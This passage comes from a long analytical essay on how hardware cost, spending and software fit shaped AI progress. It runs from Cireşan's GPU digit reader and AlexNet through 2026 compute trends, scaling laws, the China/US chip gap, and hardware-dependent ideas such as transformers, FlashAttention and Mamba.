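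The best network had 12.1 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. That difference of four digits could be luck. More importantly, a simple, old method matched the most elaborate ones once the researchers could run it long enough. Without the GPU, the same training would have taken about six months.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment supports this for digits, but the warping, which they took from work published in 2003, was also essential. The group then trained convolutional networks on GPUs. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* reported the best published results on three sets of pictures, although the network got nearly one in five wrong on CIFAR-10,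 a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

### AlexNet

AlexNet's task was much harder, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a program could make five guesses for each picture. A version of AlexNet got all five wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-best entry.

Hardware limited the size of the network. One GTX 580 had only three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of most layers on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. This resembles one of the schemes the Stanford students had tried in 1989. A network with half as many feature detectors per layer, trained on a single card, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the two-card network. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve further "simply by waiting for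 faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976.

Large clusters of ordinary computers could also supply this much computing power. The same year, a Google project used one to train a large network on frames from YouTube videos. The project's paper, *Building High-Level Features*, reported that researchers usually shrank their networks and data to finish training in a practical time, which made the results worse. A rich company could avoid this limit without GPUs, while the Toronto group did so with two GPU cards that cost about $500 each.

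### Was hardware the only obstacle?

Hinton has given different explanations for the delay. In a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, he and his co-authors again blamed the shortage of data, but named computation instead of the search for weights. Cireşan's result gives a good reason for the change, since it showed that the old method could find good weights with a fast graphics card and enough time.

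The case that a lack of data also held neural networks back is strong. AlexNet's designers observed that, until recently, collections of labelled pictures had held only tens of thousands of images. A team led by Fei-Fei Li at Princeton built ImageNet, which had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. AlexNet tended to memorize even the 1.2 million training pictures in the ImageNet competition. To limit this, its designers had to add shifted and mirrored copies and randomly switch off half the units in two layers during training, a technique called dropout. With the older, smaller collections, a faster GPU would mostly have helped a network of this size memorize the pictures sooner.

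Better methods saved computing power as well as improving accuracy. AlexNet's units used the function max(0, x), which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks with this function trained several times faster than those with the older, S-shaped one, and Krizhevsky and colleagues said they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. If "several" means five, training with the old function would have taken a month instead of six days. Dropout offset some of this saving because it roughly doubled the number of training steps.

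The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separated the effects of hardware, methods and data by rebuilding Le Cun's first digit reader 33 years later. The original digits were lost, so he used similar ones from MNIST. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days on the original workstation. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. Modern methods reduced the errors to 32 with the same small network, but required nearly four times as much training. That would have taken about 12 days on the workstation in 1989, which was inconvenient but possible. Without the new methods, using seven times as many training digits reduced the errors from 82 to 54.

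Karpathy's rebuild shows that better ideas could have more than halved the errors in 1989 on the same machine. But he already knew which ideas worked, and he thought further progress would have required a bigger computer. In *Nature of progress in deep learning*, he gave most of the credit for AlexNet to the engineers who made chips faster and disks larger, and to the services used to find and label ImageNet's pictures. By this account, cheaper hardware also helped create the data. He could not name any single change that would have brought AlexNet ten years earlier.

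The field's low standing probably also delayed its progress. In their 2017 prologue, AlexNet's designers recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Le Cun and his collaborators because it used a neural network, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Slow machines were partly responsible for this low standing. When each test of a large network took weeks or months, few people ran one, and the belief that deep networks did not work persisted for lack of evidence against it.

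### A supercomputer in 1990

We can judge how much of the delay came from the price of computing by considering what the largest machine of 1990 could have done. The fastest supercomputers that year had a peak speed of about 20 billion FLOP per second. Matrix multiplication suits such machines well, so we assume a good programmer could have reached half that speed.

The 1989 digit reader would have trained in about 17 seconds. Cireşan's best network needed more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, which at six FLOP each would have taken one to two weeks. AlexNet would have taken about 18 months, or about $6 million of machine time if the machine cost $20 million and lasted five years. Somebody would also have had to collect and label its 1.2 million photographs before the web existed. In colour at 256 by 256 pixels, they fill about 236 gigabytes, or more than 200 of the one-gigabyte disks on Le Cun's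 workstation.

So researchers could not, in practice, have built a version of AlexNet, but they could have built a very large digit reader. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the writer gwern argued that this would not have helped, because of a "Catch-22". With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers and justified more spending. But they could find those techniques only by running many failed experiments, which nobody would pay for on a supercomputer, so progress had to wait until each failure cost almost nothing.

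A hundred trials of the digit experiment, at one to two weeks each, would have occupied the supercomputer for two to four years. In 2010, a hundred graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars each could have finished them all in five days.

Gwern went further and denied that neural networks could have succeeded decades earlier. That is too strong for digit recognition, since Cireşan's group needed only backpropagation, warped images and a long training run. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme could easily have afforded a few months on a supercomputer. But most of the digit reader's remaining mistakes came from badly separated digits and wrong labels, so a much larger network would have seemed to offer little improvement. A sponsor would also have had to pay for it without the photographs that were later used to show what such networks could do.

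## 2012 to 2026: spending on AI computing outruns falling prices

Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as many. It produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is about a fivefold increase each year for thirteen years.

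Falling prices account for only part of the billionfold growth in AI computing. In a chart that Steven Ponce drew from public data, the graphics card with the best price-performance in 2008 was the GTX 280, which Cireşan's group used to train its digit reader. It offered about 500 million FLOP per second per dollar. The best card of 2022 offered over 50 billion, a hundredfold improvement in fourteen years. Companies got most of the remaining growth by buying far more chips and running them for longer.

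### How much of the growth is money

The identity for a researcher's share of computing power also works for a single training run:

training compute = money spent on the run × computing per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives about 5.2 (3.5 × 1.49), close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the rates cover different periods.

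Because these rates multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

share due to cheaper chips = log 1.49 ÷ log 5 ≈ 25 percent

Higher spending accounts for the other three-quarters. The 90 percent ranges are four- to sixfold for compute and 36 to 66 percent for chips, so the share due to cheaper chips could be 17 to 37 percent. Even at the top of that range, higher spending would account for 63 percent.

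Chip sales provide a partial check that does not depend on estimates for particular models. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. This sixteenfold rise in spending, combined with a 2.5-fold rise in performance per dollar, gave buyers 40 times as much computing power per quarter. Spending again accounts for three-quarters of the growth.

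Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Individual chips have become more expensive. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but has about 200 times the performance. In the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, computer makers often used better technology to sell similar machines at lower prices.

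AI chips are not improving especially fast by historical standards. Moravec's doubling times imply that computing per dollar grew 48 percent a year from 1965 to 1990, almost exactly the recent rate.

| Yearly change | Typical AI computer, 1965 to 1990 | Leading language models, since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing per dollar | × 1.48 | × 1.49 (since 2023) |
| Money spent on one machine or training run | × 0.69 | × 3.5 |
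| Computing power or training compute | × 1.02 | × 5 |

The table compares ordinary machines with exceptional training runs, so it overstates the change for a typical researcher. But it shows that the plateau ended for the leading laboratories because they spent more on each project, while hardware kept improving at about the same pace.

Some of the extra money went to longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This trend can't continue much longer. A run of more than about nine months is probably a mistake, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. On current trends, the leading runs will reach that limit in about 2027. Moravec used similar reasoning when he preferred to wait for cheaper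 computers rather than buy a supercomputer.

The supply of chips is another limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute, so the largest runs use a growing share of that power. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is still outside the top laboratories, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic room to grow faster than the world's supply for a few years. After that, they could keep growing that fast only if the whole industry built faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

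### How reliable the estimates are

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train their closed models, whose weights they keep private. Outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run, and they can easily be wrong by a large factor.

Anthropic gave rare direct evidence in December 2026, when it stated that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied on the same forum that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of them.

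If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times Anthropic's figure. Either a few undisclosed runs used far more compute than the typical Claude model, or growth has slowed since mid-2025. The fivefold rate is therefore a more reliable estimate for 2020 to 2025 than for the past year.

### Forecasting what a larger budget would buy

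By the early 2020s, a laboratory could forecast what a much larger computer would achieve by using scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's errors shrink as its training grows. Laboratories in the 1970s had no such forecast to give their sponsors when asking for a larger machine.

These formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this over a large amount of text.

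In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as they used more compute:

loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range, which gave laboratories some confidence in extending the curve a little further.

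Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separated the effect of a larger model from the effect of more text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict every word a person will write. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

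DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text. For about the same compute, it could train a model with a quarter of the weights on nearly five times as much text. The formula gives:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2512 ≈ 1.993

smaller model, more text: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

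The formula can also price an upgrade. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, a laboratory would do best to increase both the weights and the text by about √10, or 3.2 times. The predicted loss is then:

1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.865

A loss of 1.937 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.865 to choosing among about 6.5. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, so the third decimal place means little.

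A sponsor might find this a poor return on ten times the money. The loss also doesn't directly show what a model will be able to do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan added that the loss does not cover the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems, so the formula helps plan only part of the finished product.

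Even so, a scaling law was much better than anything Moravec could offer in 1976, when admitting a millionfold shortage might have frightened sponsors away. With a scaling law, a laboratory could admit that its model was too small and use that to argue for a larger budget.

The small training runs behind a scaling law also served as the midterm "exams" that Heilmeier had demanded. They cost little, and if their results strayed from the curve, the laboratory could stop before paying for the large run. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used thousands of times less compute.

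The largest increase in spending came after AI products had succeeded. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew at an annual rate of about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold since then. Training compute had been growing quickly since 2020, before there was much revenue. The timing suggests that forecasts based on scaling laws helped to justify the early large training runs, while customers and the investors they attracted paid for the later ones.

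### Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 brain

In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS to match the human brain, and forecast that one this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nordhaus's figures imply a conversion of 300,000 FLOP per second for each MIPS, which makes Moravec's estimate 30 trillion FLOP per second.

Under that conversion, the forecast had come true by 2022, when $1,000 spent on the best card in Ponce's chart bought over 50 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, peaks at about 56 trillion. If one MIPS instead counts as a million FLOP per second, Moravec's forecast required 100 trillion, and the RTX 5080 reaches a little over half of that. By either measure, the forecast was close for one made more than twenty years earlier.

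The comparison favors Moravec because it uses a graphics card's peak speed. In a comment on Moravec's article, Anders Sandberg had warned that MIPS figures work best for similar programs on similar machines. A graphics card would run most ordinary programs far below its peak, but it suits neural networks well, so the peak is a reasonable guide for the programs that now dominate AI.

Memory has fallen much further short. Moravec estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, less than a six-thousandth of that. A disk can hold more, but it is far too slow to supply numbers as fast as the card can process them. By Moravec's ratio, the $1,000 card has only enough memory for a 16,000-MIPS computer, though it matches his estimate of the brain's speed.

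### Supercomputers for AI after all

Moravec wrongly expected the owners of the most expensive computers to keep them for scientific calculations that no cheaper machine could do. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he asked why anyone would devote a scarce $20 million machine to creating a single artificial person, when there were plenty of real people who cost far less.

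Companies now build far more expensive machines mainly for AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At 2025 prices for Blackwell chips, the chips alone for that capacity would cost roughly $17 billion to $22 billion, about a thousand times the price of Moravec's supercomputer. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

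Moravec's argument assumed that a supercomputer would produce one artificial worker, though he explained in the same article how it could produce many. Copies of a trained program don't have to learn individually, as people do. He imagined large computers in a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, which would learn from huge collections of examples and pass the results on to many cheaper machines. AI companies now do much the same when they train a model once and run copies of it for millions of customers. This spreads the cost of training over all those customers, so training can be worthwhile even when it costs far more than any worker's salary.

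He also allowed for an exception in March 1998, when he told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, though he expected their work to speed up by less than the increase in power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built a supercomputer for it the following year.

### A researcher's share at OpenAI

The cost of training runs is a poor guide to how much computing one person can use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as coding. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. In his 1998 model, Moravec allowed $100,000 a year for a researcher's computer, or about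 $200,000 in today's money.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported much higher bills for top researchers, of up to $23,000 a day. Fortune (2026) had put the median at more than $600 a day in mid-August. The median would therefore have risen fourfold by October if OpenAI measured both medians in the same way.

The $2,400 figure is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the company's own costs are presumably lower. It covers the use of AI agents but not the chips researchers need for their experiments. It is therefore a poor measure of a researcher's total computing power, but it shows that spending per person has risen steeply at one leading company.

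The company's survey also bears on Hanson's question of whether to dismiss some researchers to buy larger machines for the rest. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the most advanced agents. Moravec had objected that a few people could not try enough ideas, however fast their computers were. This objection is weaker now that agents can try some ideas themselves. On average, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. But running time does not measure the quality of the work, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment.

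### Different buyers, different prices

How much computing a dollar buys now depends heavily on who spends it. Epoch AI compared the price-performance of the main AI chips, including these examples from 2025.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Main buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | Chinese companies, under US export controls |
| Nvidia H100 | about 1 | companies and laboratories in many countries |
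| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | mostly large data-centre companies |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | Google |

Google designs its own chips and buys them from its manufacturing partners, so it avoids Nvidia's large profit margin. Customers who rent the chips pay more than Google does, because Google adds its own margin.

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to stay within American limits on performance. Buyers spent about $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025 and got a third as much computing per dollar as H100 buyers did. This comparison slightly overstates their disadvantage, because the H20 has fast memory and runs finished models better than its peak speed suggests. Export controls can therefore reduce both the number of chips a country can buy and the computing it gets per dollar.

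### China and the United States

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units on the buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and used the units' cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers inside could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that 113,000 of its Ascend chips were in operation. Most of these are newer chips, each with about three-quarters of the performance of an H100.

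Horinger's estimated capacity was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent if it has 1.5 million, though the wide range makes either ratio uncertain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also projects that Meta will have a site with 3.7 million by then.

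Comparing single sites can mislead because a country might spread its chips over many smaller ones, but the gap in total production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, but Chinese companies have also bought chips from Nvidia and from smaller domestic makers.

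China's problem is mainly a shortage of chips. It has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*), while the United States will have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That is a little over twice as much, whereas the difference in chip production is 25-fold. American policy could therefore change the balance quickly. In an article defending export controls, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

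### Has dilution returned to universities?

University researchers have far fewer chips than companies. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that they could typically use one to eight GPUs for days or weeks. Eight H100s, which few of the researchers had, could in principle repeat AlexNet's training in two or three minutes, but would need about 5,000 years to train Grok 4 at 40 percent of their peak speed.

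Few universities now try to train large models. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent the year before. This measures who makes the best-known models, not who does the most research, but the gap in computing power between companies and universities matters most for those models.

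Governments have tried to help by pooling machines, as the Carnegie Mellon group had proposed for AI laboratories in 1971. In January 2024 the NSF opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computers contributed by government agencies and companies. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion for a full version over six years, or about $430 million a year. Buyers of AI chips spent about $196 billion in 2025, which averages more than $500 million a day.

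University researchers can fall behind companies even while their own computing power grows. At today's rate of improvement, a university group with a constant budget per person gets 49 percent more computing power each year. Computing power per researcher would stay flat only if spending per researcher fell by a third every year, for example because the number of people sharing a fixed budget grew by half. Such dilution could happen at a university where AI courses are growing quickly, but a single survey cannot show whether it is happening in general.

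The gap with the leading companies is growing much faster. If their training compute rises fivefold a year while the university group's rises 49 percent, the gap widens 3.4-fold a year, or more than 400-fold in five years. Anthropic's statement suggests recent growth may have been slower, but even if the companies' compute only doubled each year, the university group would fall further behind.

Researchers today can use the results of larger computers more easily than researchers in the 1970s could. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as recent Chinese models with open weights, which anyone may download. A university can study or adapt such a model without paying for its training. But to find out why the model behaves as it does, a researcher may need to retrain it with different data or a different method, and the university's few GPUs limit how much retraining is possible.

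## 2017 to 2026: how available hardware favours some research ideas

A university with eight GPUs and a company with a hundred thousand both own chips that are good at multiplying large matrices. Ideas that consist mostly of such multiplications benefit fully from cheaper and larger hardware, while others may benefit very little. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions".

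### How an idea can lose

Sometimes no available hardware can run an idea. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. According to Hooker, engineers had to rediscover memory and conditional branching a century later, when electronics made them practical.

Other ideas can run on the available hardware, but too slowly to be competitive. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which she thinks unsuitable processors held back for about three decades. Google's 2012 project on YouTube frames used 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. Hooker slightly overstates the role of hardware, since data and training methods were also lacking.

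Missing software can hold back research as much as slow hardware can. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Most people who wanted to try a neural network used low-level languages such as C++ and had to write much of the basic code themselves.

Hooker argued that specialized chips make it more expensive to pursue ideas outside mainstream research. When ordinary processors improved, nearly every program ran faster. If a chip makes only matrix multiplication 100 times faster, a program that spends 99 percent of its time on that operation runs about 50 times faster, but one that spends half its time on it runs only about twice as fast. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers want a lasting use for it, which an unproven idea rarely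 offers.

### The transformer

Until 2017 the leading translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a set of numbers called its state, which it needs to process the next word. A 1,000-word text therefore takes 1,000 steps in order, and a GPU cannot divide them among its processors. The GPU can process several texts at once, but fewer fit in its memory when they are long.

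Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training text at the same time. It computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It then compares every query with every key, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

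Q, K and V are matrices with one row per word, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Almost all the computation is in the two matrix multiplications, which keep a GPU busy.

Existing software influenced even the details of this formula. Another way of comparing queries with keys, called additive attention, needs about as much arithmetic and had worked better for long keys. Vaswani and colleagues chose multiplication because they could use highly optimized code for it, and added the division by √d to correct its weakness with long keys.

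"Attention Is All You Need" reports training the base Transformer in 12 hours and a larger one in 3.5 days, both on eight P100 GPUs. The table compares these with GNMT, an earlier recurrent system from Google, and ConvS2S, a convolutional network. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| Network | Design | BLEU, English to German | Training cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNMT | recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
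| ConvS2S | convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Transformer, large | attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The base transformer beat GNMT at a seventh of the cost. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated these costs from training time and the speed of the chips:

8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion FLOP per second × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

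This figure is the amount of computing the chips could have done in 3.5 days, which can be more than the network needed. If a recurrent network leaves a GPU half idle, the idle half still counts towards its total, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the idea and how well it fits the hardware.

The convolutional network also processes all positions at once, but the base transformer scored two points higher with about a third of the training computation. Parallel processing therefore can't be the only reason for the transformer's success. Another may be that attention connects any two words directly. In a recurrent network, information has to pass through every word between them.

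Attention also needed less arithmetic than a recurrent layer for ordinary sentences. For n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, attention takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer takes n × d². With 50 words and d = 512, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. The advantage reverses above 512 words, and at 5,120 words attention needs ten times as many operations. The transformer suited the sentence-length text of 2017, but longer texts later gave researchers a reason to look for alternatives.

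### Capsule networks and missing software

The inventors of capsule networks wanted to fix two weaknesses of convolutional networks, which cope badly with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that the new operations in capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but were hard to run efficiently on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

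Software for these chips depends on a small set of carefully tuned routines, called kernels. A researcher with a new operation can use a compiler to generate a kernel for it. Barham and Isard tried this with an ordinary convolution, and in one case the result was eight times too slow after an hour of searching. Another compiler produced code that ran faster than hand-written code after about 17 minutes, but a complete program may need many kernels. For capsules, the fastest solution was to combine existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

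Barham and Isard complained that engineers were getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Their figures support this but provide little evidence about the merit of capsule networks, because the eightfold slowdown was for a convolution, and Barham and Isard did not show that capsules would have recognized pictures better with good kernels.

Even familiar programs can fail on a different chip. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues tested more than 60 functions from each of three popular software libraries. Of the PyTorch functions, 8 percent failed at least partly on a GPU and 44 percent on a TPU. Of those that ran on both, 81 percent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

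With JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, only 3 percent of functions failed on the TPU and 92 percent ran faster there than on the GPU, so the TPU itself was not the main problem. These were short tests of individual functions, so start-up delays may have inflated some of the slowdowns, and the libraries have changed since. Still, a researcher who had written a program in PyTorch could not simply move it to a TPU to see whether it ran better.

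### Sparse networks

Researchers can often set many of a network's weights to zero with little loss of quality. Setting half of them to zero halves the multiplications needed, but a GPU saves time only if it can skip the zeros with little extra work. When the zeros are irregularly placed, the program must also store the positions of the remaining weights. If half the weights are zero, the positions can take up as much memory as the weights.

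*Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) measured how many weights in one layer of a recurrent network had to be zero before skipping them saved time. With the paper's new kernel, the threshold was 71 percent. Chipmakers' existing libraries reached the same speed only with 14 times fewer non-zero weights, or about 98 percent zeros. Engineers had written those libraries for scientific calculations, where matrices with that many zeros are common.

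Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, supports a regular pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, according to *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026). The chip handles this pattern easily, but imposing it makes the model's predictions worse. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, measured by perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity was 5.5 for the original model, 6.9 with half the weights removed wherever they mattered least, and 11.3 with half removed in Nvidia's pattern.

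In 2020 Hooker thought the next few generations of chips or kernels would probably correct the bias against irregularly placed zeros. Progress has been slower than that. Lu and colleagues reported the first kernel to beat ordinary multiplication on GPUs with fast memory when half the values are zero, but it is still slower when the model processes many tokens at once.

### FlashAttention

Attention fits a GPU well, but the usual way of computing it wasted most of the time writing a table of scores for every pair of tokens to the GPU's main memory and reading it back for the next step. For 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each, with 16 sets of scores per layer, the table takes up about 2 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per score. Several groups had proposed approximations that skip part of the table, but many of these reduced the arithmetic without saving any time.

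In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) blamed the movement of data. An A100 reads its main memory at 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. Its on-chip memory is roughly ten times as fast but holds only about 20 megabytes, far too little for the table. FlashAttention therefore calculates the table in blocks that fit on the chip and discards each block after using it.

Softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on the total for its whole row. The program solves it by keeping a running maximum m and a running sum s for each row. After two blocks, these are:

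m = max(m₁, m₂)

s = e^(m₁ − m) × s₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × s₂

It rescales its earlier results whenever m or s changes, so the answer is the same as with the full table. During training, it recalculates the scores for backpropagation instead of fetching them from memory.

| Attention in GPT-2 medium, on an A100 | Usual method | FlashAttention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 66.6 billion FLOP | 75.2 billion FLOP |
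| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 gigabytes | 4.4 gigabytes |
| Time | 41.7 milliseconds | 7.3 milliseconds |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than the usual method but finished nearly six times sooner, so choosing between them by FLOP would have meant choosing the slower one. The usual method moved 40.3 gigabytes, which takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed, or roughly half to two-thirds of that method's running time.

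This also made it harder for other designs to compete with the transformer. Some approximations were still faster than FlashAttention on texts of more than about 1,000 tokens, but a new design now had to beat a version of attention that experts had tuned for the chip. The tuning has continued with FlashAttention-3, which was written for features of the H100 and was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its predecessor, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Ideas with few users seldom get new kernels for each generation of chips.

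### Mamba and the return of recurrent networks

When a transformer writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network only has to keep its state. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a recurrent design that a GPU can train in parallel. In simplified form, each step is:

new state = a × old state + b

The numbers a and b depend on the current token but not on the old state. Two steps in a row therefore combine into one of the same form:

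a₂ × (a₁ × state + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × state + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The GPU can combine neighbouring pairs of steps at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so it can compute the final state after 1,024 steps in ten rounds. Older recurrent networks applied an S-shaped function at every step, so their steps cannot be combined this way.

Mamba's designers also borrowed FlashAttention's approach to memory and expanded the state only in the chip's fast memory. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of such models, puts the gain at 20 to 40 times.

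Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2's designers simplified the state update so that the GPU's matrix units could do the work, which made the model faster to train but less expressive. On a test of simple arithmetic that requires keeping track of a changing value, Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

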